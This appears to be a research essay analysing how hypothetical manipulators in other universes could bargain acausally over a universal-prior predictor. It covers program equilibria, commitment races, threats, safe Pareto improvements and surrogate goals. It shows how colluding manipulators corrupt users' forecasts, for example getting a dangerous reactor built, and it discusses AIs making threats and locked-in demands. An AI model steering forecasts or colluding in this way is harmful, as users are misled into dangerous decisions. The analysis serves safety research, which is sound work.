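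Even perfect correlation doesn't always make cooperation an equilibrium. In one of Treutlein's examples, each party is one of two equally likely types, and parties of the same type always act alike. A party can provide 2 units of value to members of both types, or 3 to its own type and nothing to the other. With one other party, cooperating is worth at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5, so cooperation fails. With ten others, if both types make the same choice, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18.

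Treutlein proves that any definite plan of action is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every party as a Nash equilibrium. In the contest, this covers half effort, 5% effort and many lopsided arrangements that leave each party with at least 5.99. All-out fighting also qualifies, because every Nash equilibrium does. We can therefore conclude only that agents who reason evidentially could keep a bargain, not that they would. His proof also assumes that anyone who departs from the agreed plan expects the others to have abandoned it too, which is what the manipulators most need to establish. Treutlein calls the assumption of a shared belief too restrictive unless something forces the parties to have one, such as repeated dealings or mutual simulation.

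### Promises written as programs

Game theorists have studied a version of mutual inspection since the 1980s. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credits Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004. The simplest such program for a prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3, using the payoffs from the two separate rooms.

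Tennenholtz also proved the much more general result that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others were trying to hurt it (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). But the proof relies on comparing the programs' text, so two programs defect against each other if they express the same rule slightly differently. Manipulators have no shared programming tradition, so their texts would almost certainly differ.

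In 2014 Barasz and several colleagues, including Christiano, suggested having the programs look for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gets them out. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate:

1. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
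2. The programs' proof system can verify step 1.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
4. So S has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The wording of the two programs no longer has to match. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opaque program, such as a large neural network. Proving something useful about a whole civilisation would be at least as difficult.

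A program can also run its opponent, although two programs that do this to each other may never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level there is a chance ε that the program cooperates without running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Each level above then copies that cooperation, until the original programs cooperate too.

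If ε is 1%, the chain is 100 levels long on average, and the chance that it exceeds 1,000 levels is about 1 in 23,000. A program that always defects gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, so it gains only 0.04 from the other program's occasional cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* compares the method to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move in a repeated game.

The parties don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld's later paper, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), showed that the simulating program and the proof-seeking FairBot cooperate with each other. This would help manipulators, who have to design their promises separately. The programs can be too generous, though, since they also cooperate with a program that always cooperates. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses how to avoid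 this.

### Ten programs instead of two

With more than two players, Oesterheld's method can require an ever-growing number of simulations. If a program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average. With ten players and ε at 1%, each simulation starts an average of 8.91 others, which makes about 56,000 at the fifth level alone. To guarantee that the process finishes, each of the ten programs would have to cooperate outright at least eight-ninths of the time, which would do little to deter cheating.

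A program could simulate one randomly chosen opponent instead, but it might then punish the wrong player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three players get 6 each if all cooperate, and player 2 can gain 5 by defecting. Players 1 and 3 can each reduce player 2's payoff by 3, so both must punish player 2 to make the defection unprofitable. Player 3 does this by defecting too, so if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

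Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. A program in the fifth round simulates all the programs in the first four, a program in the first round simulates none, and no program can tell whether it is being simulated. The programs can then sustain nearly every outcome in which each player does better than under the worst punishment. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can, although a similar result holds if each player's contribution simply adds to the others' payoffs.

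Manipulators would probably need the shared numbers because their contributions don't simply add up. They might get these numbers as they would for a lottery, by scrambling the user's data with a fixed rule. But they would have to agree on the rule before they could rely on it to keep any other agreement.

### When nobody can read the code exactly

Manipulators don't send each other their programs, so they must rely on simulations or estimates. Simulation has one advantage over inspection on Earth, where a dishonest party might hand over false code. A civilisation can't disguise the laws and starting conditions of its own universe. It could, however, behave well until it reached a stage that would take its rivals too much computation to simulate, and then cheat.

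A civilisation could make its promise easier for rivals to check by putting a small, simple program in permanent control of its equipment for influencing predictors. Rivals would then have to simulate its history only up to the point where it installed the program. They would also need to be confident that it couldn't remove the program later or secretly build a second set of equipment.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes that the argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies if the parties can only estimate what the others will do. Suppose each of two programs cooperates with whatever probability it expects from the other. If both expect 100%, both cooperate, and if both expect 0%, both defect, so the expectations are correct in either case. The post considers a program called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. Two NicerBots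 can predict each other correctly only if both are certain to cooperate, because at any lower probability each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other.

But NicerBot is not the best response to itself. If it adds one percentage point, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time can still be certain that NicerBot will cooperate. With the two-room payoffs, that opponent expects 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.02, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Each side therefore has a reason to be a little less cooperative than the other expects.

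Accurate estimates may still be good enough. In the ten-manipulator contest, suppose nine manipulators hold back only if they judge that the tenth will, and that they misjudge compliance and cheating equally often. The tenth then benefits from halving its effort if the others are right at least 85% of the time. The better bargain requires them to be right about 95% of the time.

Population statistics wouldn't provide this kind of accuracy, however precise they were. Metacosmology might show that 90% of civilisations with a certain history keep their promises. Rivals would make the same estimate about a civilisation whether or not it kept its own promise, so breaking the promise wouldn't change what they did. The civilisation has a reason to comply only if its rivals' judgement depends on its actual choice, or if it regards its choice as evidence about civilisations like itself, which is evidential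 cooperation again.

DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that program equilibrium, which is sometimes taken as proof that acausal reasoning works, doesn't ordinarily require it. If another agent is going to read my program, my choice of program causes that agent to act differently, so causal decision theory can recommend a conditional promise. In separate universes, a rival reads a simulated copy, and the original's choice has no effect on the rival. Manipulators can use the design of these programs, but causal decision theory gives them no reason to adopt one unless they might themselves be the copies.

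### An ordinary causal reason to commit

Christiano raised a similar problem about manipulation itself in the 2021 exchange. A civilisation has a reason to influence a predictor only if what it does is closely enough connected to what the user concludes about it. Manipulators lose some of their weight if few agents accept this connection as a reason to act, and he wrote that the whole argument fails if none do. He expected many people to disagree with him mainly on this point.

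Christiano's answer was that the user might simulate the early history of various civilisations to see whether they commit to influencing predictors. A simulated civilisation's behaviour would then change the user's beliefs by ordinary cause and effect. A civilisation that can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation therefore has a reason to make the commitment even under causal decision theory. Christiano thought this was in some sense the most robust version of his argument.

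A civilisation can have a strong reason to keep the agreement even if it thinks it is probably the original. Suppose it puts the chance of being in the user's simulation at 1%, and the commitment uses the same resources either way. It should go ahead if success would be worth more than 100 times those resources. But it has to make the commitment hard to undo while it is still unsure whether it is simulated. Once it has clearly outlived any simulation the user would run, a causal decision theorist would see no point in continuing.

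This argument supports manipulation, but by itself it doesn't support a bargain between manipulators. A simulated civilisation moves the user's forecast further towards its own goals by committing to a full effort than by committing to restraint. Its rivals aren't watching the user's simulation, so they don't hold back in return. Causal decision theory therefore recommends a full effort, as it did in the contest.

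The result changes if the rivals also simulate one another's early histories. Before anyone can run such simulations, each civilisation could promise to hold back if it later finds that the others made the same promise. Promising this early avoids an endless chain of simulations.

In the invented contest, suppose each of the nine rivals runs one such simulation of the tenth manipulator and holds back only if the simulated copy makes the promise. The tenth then has a 1-in-10 chance of being the original and a 9-in-10 chance of being one of the copies:

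- If it is the original, promising loses it 6.17 points, because it gets 7.98 when it could have had 14.15.
- If it is a copy, promising makes one more rival hold back, which is worth 0.91 points to the original.

The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82 points and the expected loss is 0.1 × 6.17 = 0.62, so a causal decision theorist would make the promise. This assumes that a copy cares what happens to the original, and that making the promise guarantees keeping it. The margin is narrow enough that promising is no longer worthwhile if two of the nine rivals ignore the arrangement and make a full effort.

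### The claim that separate universes can't trade

Heinen would reject all of these routes. In arguing against trade through perfect simulations, he assumes that such a simulation is qualitatively identical to a real universe. Real universes can't communicate with each other, so a civilisation can't communicate with its own perfect simulation. Heinen concludes that the civilisation can't trade this way, because it would have to observe the simulation to do so.

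The argument goes wrong between the first two steps. Two universes can't communicate if nothing connects them, which depends on their location rather than their contents. Even if a simulation matches a distant universe exactly, its owner can examine the computer it runs on and read the results without changing anything inside the simulation. Heinen adds that reading the results would change the owner's own universe and so divert it from its original path, but this is a real difficulty only for equals who try to simulate each other completely.

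Heinen argues that small errors in an imperfect simulation would build up until it no longer matched its target, and nobody could detect the mismatch. A simpler intelligence that simulated a more complex one would also fall behind. To prevent this, the parties would need a limit on how complex any of them could become, but they could only agree on that limit through the trade it was supposed to make possible.

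Heinen was responding to Scott Alexander, whose civilisations negotiate in real time and predict each other's every move. A bargain over a predictor only requires the parties to know roughly what the others want and whether they keep promises. A simulation can get these right even if it gets many details of a civilisation's history wrong. If nobody has to respond to anyone else's latest move, a time lag doesn't matter. The parties then don't need a limit on complexity to stay synchronised, so the circularity doesn't arise. Heinen's objection still applies where a civilisation's goals or honesty depend on small accidents of its history, since an approximate simulation could then produce confident but wrong predictions.

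His last objection is that we don't understand consciousness well enough to assume that a universe could be purely mathematical. The objection matters for Alexander's story, in which powerful minds capture conscious beings in simulations. But the universal prior involves only programs that print data, and their inhabitants could influence a forecast without being conscious.

### Whether manipulators would reason this way

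DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory is enough to connect two agents' choices. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts when exact calculation is impossible. If two agents decide on the spot to follow a theory that favours cooperation, he wants a separate argument that either one's decision settles the other's.

Self-knowledge can also weaken the evidence. DiGiovanni appeals to the "Tickle Defense", the argument that an act stops being evidence about its hidden causes once the agent knows enough about what moved it to act. In Oesterheld's illustration, wet grass doesn't suggest that it rained if you already know that a sprinkler watered the lawn. Likewise, a manipulator might know that it leans towards restraint because of something peculiar to its own history, in which case its restraint would be little evidence about anyone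 else.

Oesterheld would answer that the correlation comes from the reasoning itself. The manipulator doesn't know what it will conclude until it has finished reasoning, and others who work through the same problem may well reach the same conclusion. This is more convincing if the parties face the same problem, as ten manipulators of equal weight might. A civilisation that expects to win any fight has a reason to cheat that its weaker rivals lack, so neither side can learn much from the other's choice.

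Successful civilisations also may not use acausal decision theories at all. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. People who take only the closed box usually leave richer, but causal decision theory still recommends taking both because the contents of the closed box can no longer change.

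DiGiovanni favours taking one box in the standard version, but he doesn't think this shows that one-boxers would outcompete everyone else. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet such predictors can commit in advance to taking one box, because the commitment causes the predictors to fill that box. He also mentions evidence that some learning methods favour causal behaviour. In one example, a learning agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict it. The agent sometimes defects at random to see what happens. The opponent can't predict these defections, so they are rewarded, and the agent learns to defect all the time.

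A commenter called interstice objected that an agent which keeps making such commitments ends up acting as an acausal theory recommends, so selection does favour acausal behaviour. In their example, a predictor pays $10,000 if a coin lands one way, but only to someone who would have handed over $100 if it had landed the other way. Before the toss, agreeing to pay is worth $4,950 on average, so even a causal decision theorist would commit to it. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, argued that if causal agents often turn themselves into acausal ones, causal decision theory is losing the competition.

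DiGiovanni replied that these agents benefit only from commitments that influence what others expect of them. Selection would favour those commitments, but not sacrifices that can't change anyone's expectations. A bargain with unreachable universes is a very clear example of such a sacrifice, unless the causal route through simulations is available. In a later review of his post, he called "equilibrium" a misleading way to think about acausal trade, which would also count against relying on dependency equilibria.

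The doubt is weaker for manipulators than for civilisations in general. A strict causal decision theorist that was sure it wasn't in a simulation would never try to steer a predictor in another universe, so it wouldn't take part in the contest. If only one civilisation in a hundred accepted acausal reasons, manipulators would lose about 7 bits of weight, but nearly all the remaining manipulators would accept such reasons.

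Civilisations that try to steer a predictor need not all accept reasons to compromise. A civilisation steers a predictor because it thinks the predictor's user is modelling its behaviour, much as the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the person choosing. To hold back for its rivals' sake, it must also believe that they are modelling it, or that strangers with opposed goals will reason as it does. A functional decision theorist could accept that its choice is linked to the user's model of it but doubt that its choice is linked to what its rivals do.

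DiGiovanni is fairly optimistic that agents would keep an agreement if they can make credible conditional commitments and already want the same outcome. He worries more about agents who each insist on a different agreement, since each may gain by committing to its own demand before learning what the others have demanded.

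## How bargaining without contact can end in conflict

Two manipulators can both want a deal, and both keep their promises, but still end up fighting because they had different deals in mind. In the earlier examples, A's program is three bits shorter than B's, so A has eight times B's weight in the universal prior. Suppose A thinks influence should follow weight and demands 8/9 of the prize, while B thinks two parties should divide it equally and demands 1/2. Together they demand

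8/9 + 1/2 = 25/18

which is 7/18 more than there is.

The outcome depends on how much a fight uses up. In the earlier example, it took 0.1 from each party, leaving A with 0.789 and B with 0.011. A would then rather fight than accept 1/2, and if B understood this, it would accept 1/9 rather than fight. The clash is harder to resolve if A would lose more than 7/18 of the prize by fighting, because A would then rather accept 1/2 than fight, which gives B a reason to hold out.

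Suppose a fight uses up nine-tenths of what each party wins, as it did in the unlimited contest between ten manipulators. If both parties give way, A asks for 1/2 and B for 1/9, and they split the remaining 7/18 equally. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B insists on 1/2 | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 8/9 | 0.089, 0.011 | 0.889, 0.111 |
| A gives way | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.694, 0.306 |

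Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each party does best by insisting while the other gives way, and both do very badly if neither gives way.

### Choosing an equilibrium and choosing beliefs

The game has two Nash equilibria in which each party makes a definite choice. A insists and B gives way in one, and they swap roles in the other. If each party plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both insist and they fight. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, calls this the equilibrium selection problem. He was writing about AI developers whose systems will have to deal with one another. He pointed out that an agent can do arbitrarily badly by playing an equilibrium strategy if the other agent has chosen a different equilibrium.

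Two players who both want to be fair may still end up in conflict, because they may disagree about what is fair. In Clifton's version of Chicken, one player has more to gain than the other. If they take turns equally, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. They could instead take unequal turns so that their averages match, or the player who can do more harm might expect a larger share. People could defend any of these arrangements as fair.

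Clifton's other problem, prior selection, concerns what the parties believe about each other. His example is a threat whose target doesn't know whether the threatener is committed to carrying it out. Suppose the target would lose 20 units by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in only if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed is above 20%. The threatener believes that the target puts this chance at 50%, so it commits. The target actually puts it at 10% and refuses, and the threatener carries out a threat that hurts them both. If they had started from the same beliefs, the threatener would have predicted the refusal and made no threat.

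Different beliefs could produce the 25/18 clash even if A and B both divided by weight. A might calculate that its program is three bits shorter than B's in the user's language, while B, guessing a different language, calculates that the programs are equally long. A would then demand 8/9 and B would demand 1/2.

Studying the rival may not correct such mistakes. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton discusses cases where several models of another agent are hard to tell apart on the available evidence. A simulation of B's early history might fit both a civilisation that will fight for its half and one that is bluffing.

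Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on an equilibrium, or at least on a procedure for forming shared beliefs in high-stakes disputes. Manipulators have no contact with each other, so they can't do this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that even parties who can talk have trouble, because each gains by claiming to expect the outcome it prefers. They add that sincere optimism can also rule out a deal. If A and B each insist and are 90% sure that the other will give way, A expects 0.81 and B expects 0.45. These add up to 1.26, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies them both.

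A group of three or more may have no stable deal. In the standard bargaining model of war, two states that know all the facts and can keep their promises always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that war can be an equilibrium once there are three states. Three manipulators might also lack a stable deal. In an invented case, they have equal weight and the predictor follows only the heaviest hypothesis, so any two of them can join forces and take everything. However the three divide the prize, some pair has at most two-thirds of it and would gain by breaking the agreement.

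### The race to commit

In Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it happen. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that an agent that cares only about consequences will likewise give way to a commitment it can no longer change, so whoever commits first can take most of the gains. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, before it has thought very hard. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they end up in conflict.

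The payoffs for A and B show how strong this temptation can be. Suppose that if B waits, it will find A already committed to 8/9 and get 0.111. If B instead commits to 1/2 without looking, it gets 0.5 if A can still respond and 0.011 if A has already committed. B should commit blindly if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A can still respond. The weaker party has more reason to be reckless, because giving way would leave it with so little. A has more to lose by fighting, so its threshold is 51%. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other can still respond, both will commit and they will fight.

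By "first", Kokotajlo means first in the order in which an agent learns things and makes choices, because clock time would mean nothing between separate universes. A and B can each commit before learning about the other, so each is first from its own point of view. He considers acausal bargaining an especially dangerous case because others are predicting an agent's thoughts and responding to them. The agent can't bluff, and it is under constant pressure to stop thinking and commit.

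DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before they can check what the other has done. Each could add an escape clause, promising to drop its demand if it turned out to be incompatible with the other's. But an AI might leave the clause out because it worries that a rival who saw it would demand more.

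Kokotajlo argues that even advanced agents may not foresee the disaster in time, because they have to decide how long to think before committing, and the race pushes them to commit too soon. They may be much wiser later, when they can no longer change the commitment. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI ("ASI") could resist this pressure by not simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitment. Four days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends the proposal only as a way to stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. Not simulating B does prevent B from pressuring A. But if B doesn't simulate A either, they can still demand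 a combined 25/18 of the prize.

### Does bargaining early remove the quarrel?

Christiano hoped that manipulators would strike bargains early in their history, and Oesterheld's cake machine showed how parties can gain by agreeing before they know who will benefit. Suppose neither A nor B knows yet whose program is shorter. Each has an even chance of being the heavier party, so dividing by weight gives each an expected share of

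(8/9 + 1/9) / 2 = 1/2

An equal division gives the same. Neither agent has a selfish reason to prefer one rule to the other unless it has diminishing returns, in which case it would choose the equal division.

They still have to pick the same rule. If each chooses by tossing a coin, they match half the time. In another quarter of cases, the heavier party asks for half and the lighter one for a ninth, which leaves part of the total unclaimed. In the last quarter, their demands add up to 25/18 of the total, and they fight. Bargaining early has removed the conflict of interest but left a coordination problem, which is probably easier because each party only wants to choose the rule it expects the other to choose.

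But a civilisation with simple physics may discover its strong position too soon. It also understands less about bargaining early on, so it may adopt a crude rule that it would later reject.

Because manipulators study each other by simulation, they could also gain by rushing to make demands. A rival can check early demands more easily, just as it can early promises. If B fixes its demand for half the prize in its first thousand years of civilisation, A is more likely to find out in time to give way.

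So bargaining early helps if the parties commit to a rule that treats them alike before they know their weights. A party that instead commits early to a particular share is competing in the race to commit first.

### What a threat would look like

B's demand for half the prize isn't necessarily a threat. B may think an equal split is fair and be prepared to compete if it doesn't get one. The demand becomes a threat if B promises to do something it has no reason to do except to hurt A.

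For example, suppose B controls a ninth of the forecast if A and B fight. B would normally use this share to promote its own goals, but it could threaten to push for whatever A hates most. Suppose A considers that outcome three times as bad as control of the predictor is good. Carrying out the threat would then lower A's utility by 3 × 1/9 = 0.333, and B would get nothing for its own goals.

Take the cheaper fight, which uses up 0.1 for each party. The threat moves the disagreement point:

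| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fight | 0.789 | 0.011 |
| B carries out its threat | 0.456 | −0.100 |
| Nash bargain based on the ordinary fight | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Nash bargain based on the threat | 7/9 | 2/9 |

B doubles its share by threatening to make both of them worse off. This works only if A learns of the threat, believes it, and accepts the threatened outcome as the starting point for the bargain. A could make threats too, and its greater weight would make them more damaging.

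The parties may also disagree about what counts as a threat. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

The difference between those standards can be tiny. In the earlier example with a program that served both goals, the Nash solution gives A 0.893 and B 0.375, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 0.895 and 0.366. If each party insists on the rule that favours it, they could end up in conflict over less than a hundredth of what is at stake.

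### An obvious rule

Perhaps one rule is so natural that everyone will find it. Dividing the prize by weight is a good candidate, because manipulators already have to estimate weight to know how much influence they have. Two civilisations that had never heard of each other might both think of this rule, much as two strangers might both think of the numbers 1 to 5 in the trillionaire's letter.

But even Nash's well-known rule has versions that disagree. With the expensive fight as the disagreement point, the ordinary version gives A 0.539 and B 0.461. The version based on Harsanyi and Selten's work uses the parties' weights as exponents, and it gives A 8/9 and B 1/9. If each party followed the version that favours it, their demands would add up to 1.35, which would reproduce most of the original clash.

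Game theorists haven't found a general way to choose between equilibria. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem". A focal rule could still prevent many fights if most civilisations chose it, but those that chose another rule would need some protection when they met.

### Refusing to reward unfair demands

A party can remove the reward for an unfair demand by refusing it often enough. It doesn't have to refuse every time. If B thinks half is fair and A demands 8/9, B can give way with a probability of 51%. With the expensive fight, A then expects

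0.51 × 0.889 + 0.49 × 0.089 = 0.497

which is slightly less than the half it could have had by asking for that. A gains nothing by asking for more, and B avoids about half the fights that would follow if it always refused.

But A may apply the same policy to B. If A thinks a ninth is fair for B, it can give way to a demand for half only about 20% of the time without making that demand worthwhile for B. If both parties insist on their own idea of a fair split and give way independently at these rates, they fight about 39% of the time, which is much better than fighting every time but still very wasteful.

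Refusal also deters only rivals that expect it. A rival that committed itself after wrongly predicting that B would give way can't undo its mistake, and B's policy then determines only how often that mistake harms them both.

### Making failure less expensive

The parties could agree to make failed bargains less harmful instead of trying to prevent every one. Oesterheld proposed an early version of this idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer formalized it in 2022 as "safe Pareto improvements". A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have bargained, so they don't need to agree on what would have happened.

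DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties about to fight over territory. They could hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Similarly, A and B could keep their incompatible demands but draw lots for the predictor at 8 to 1, instead of fighting, when the bargain fails. A's payoff rises from 0.089 to an expected 0.889, and B's from 0.011 to 0.111.

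Other replacements for the fight would also make both of them better off:

| If the demands clash | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| They draw lots in proportion to weight | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| They draw lots in proportion to their demands | 0.640 | 0.360 |
| Each gets what it would have had by giving way | 0.500 | 0.111 |

A prefers the first lottery, which gives it everything it demanded, and B prefers the second. If they insist on different replacements, they face the same bargaining problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem.

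DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution using programs that can read one another. Each program first computes the outcome of the parties' original strategies. If that outcome is wasteful, each program outputs a set of acceptable alternatives, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, the programs select an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their original strategies.

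They prove that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to include enough alternatives to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff, which is the least that party could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the Chicken game, this is 1/2 for A and 1/9 for B, as the last row of the table shows. Each party gets at least what it would have had by giving way, so the total rises from 0.1 to at least 0.61. Both can accept this because it gives neither party more than the other had already offered it.

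The guarantee is weaker if A and B could have divided the prize in any proportion. Giving the whole prize to one of them wastes nothing but leaves the other with nothing, so the guaranteed minimum for each is zero. Even the more destructive fight leaves them both with more than that, so the guarantee would help only if fighting could destroy more than the prize was worth.

### What the improvement assumes

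The proof assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, which fits manipulators in separate universes. It also assumes that they can read each other's programs exactly, including how each would have responded to a different program. As with program equilibrium, approximate simulations may not be enough. Both parties must also be able to compute the draw in each lottery and be bound by the result.

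The parties also have to believe that nobody will punish them for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni notes that a rival might use a crude test, such as whether a party uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against parties that do. He also says that one of the 2024 algorithms offers its fallback too freely, which encourages others to exploit it, though he expects a conditional offer would fix this.

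A deeper problem is that making failure safer can encourage both agents to demand more. With a guarantee of 1/2 for A and 1/9 for B, A now gets 1/2 when B insists, whether or not A gives way. If B gives way, A does better by insisting. B faces a similar choice, so both have reason to insist every time and may get only their guaranteed amounts.

A and B could have done better without the guarantee. The original Chicken game has a third equilibrium, in which A insists 66% of the time and B insists 32% of the time. They fight in 21% of cases, but A's expected payoff is still 0.632 and B's is 0.177. The guarantee improves the result for any fixed pair of demands, but it can leave both worse off if it changes what they demand.

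DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires a party to make the same demand it would have made if its rival had not joined the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its rival would not join. A party meets the first condition but not the second if it demands 60% whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded 50% had it known beforehand that the rival would not join. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition rivals would require.

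Sauerberg and Oesterheld take another approach, which keeps the incentives of the original game. The players play a "token game", whose moves have no effect by themselves, and commit to act in the real game according to the token game's result. In one version of Chicken with a spare option, they turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so a collision gives each player −2 instead of −9.

A and B can't do this in their simple dispute. Every outcome except the fight already uses the whole prize, so nothing is left to improve those outcomes in step with the fight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve a similar case with an outsider who pays the players in advance and receives a larger payment if they would have collided. It is hard to see who could make such a payment between universes.

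A program that serves both goals could supply the missing value. In the earlier example, it was worth 0.8 to A and 0.7 to B, for a total of 1.5, more than the 25/18 they demanded together. If B could transfer 0.089 to A, perhaps by conceding something on another decision, A would get the 8/9 it demanded and B would keep 0.611, more than it demanded. This depends on the parties finding such a program and being able to transfer value without loss.

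Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made improvements possible much more often and increased the gains. It also tended to make choosing between improvements a harder bargaining problem, because the players could use payments to shift gains from one to the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games require the players to make a joint binding agreement before play, and manipulators would have to reach that agreement without contact.

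### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. A adopts an extra goal, such as preventing some harmless pattern from appearing in the user's data, and responds to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against its real goals. If the harmless threat is slightly easier for B to carry out, B has reason to make that threat instead.

In the earlier example, B still gets 2/9 if A gives in. If A refuses and B carries out the harmless threat, A's real goals keep 0.789 instead of 0.456, and B is no worse off than before. But B has to know about the surrogate goal and believe that A will treat it seriously. If A becomes more willing to refuse because the threat is harmless, B will go back to threatening what A really cares about.

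DiGiovanni says surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments. If A fixes its demands first, it can expect later threats to target a surrogate goal it doesn't care about yet, so it has little reason to keep its demands modest. If A adopts the surrogate goal first, it already cares about those threats and wouldn't want to inflate its demands.

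The order of commitments matters for a civilisation in a hurry to make them. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that a crude early commitment could make them impossible later. If B first commits to fighting for half the prize whatever happens, it can't accept a lottery afterwards, even if both parties would prefer it to fighting.

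## What a compromise would mean for the people using the predictor

Christiano's 2018 reply to X4vier gives users little reason to hope that manipulators will keep fighting each other. Two manipulators who contradict each other may seem less dangerous than two who agree, but anyone who counts on their rivalry has already conceded that the forecast is corrupted.

In the earlier example, two opposed manipulators each have 100 times the intended model's weight. Suppose the user asks whether a new reactor is safe, and will build it only if the predicted chance that it is safe is above 80%. The table shows the forecast the user sees when the intended model's estimate is 90% and when it is 10%.

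| Who is steering | Intended model gives 90% | Intended model gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 10% |
| Two manipulators, one for yes and one for no | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| One manipulator, for yes | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Both in a coalition for yes, at full effort | 99.95% | 99.55% |
| The same coalition at a twentieth of full effort | 99.1% | 91.8% |

None of the last four cases preserves the intended model's forecast. When the manipulators cancel out, the honest figure can fall by 80 percentage points while the figure the user sees changes by only 0.4 points. The user leaves the reactor unbuilt both times, so the manipulator that wanted this outcome gets its way despite being no stronger than its rival. If the user had been willing to build at 40%, the rival would have gotten its way.

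A coalition that holds back leaves the honest forecast slightly more influence, but still not enough to change the decision. The coalition needs only a little over 3.5 times the intended model's weight to get a dangerous reactor built. The user may also be worse off than with two rivals, because a forecast of 50% on a question that engineers can investigate gives some warning that the predictor is useless, while a forecast of 99% looks like an answer.

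If a coalition shares influence by lottery, the losers have to support the winner or drop out before the decision. Suppose ten manipulators, each with 100 times the intended model's weight, draw lots, and the winner pushes for a no. If the other nine keep copying the honest forecast of 90%, the user sees 81% and builds the reactor.

The user can still get honest forecasts on questions that no manipulator cares about, because manipulators copy the data to keep their weight. Xu is unsure whether these forecasts are safe. Some civilisations might simply want to predict well, and so might try to make the user's universe more predictable.

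### Agreement without a bargain

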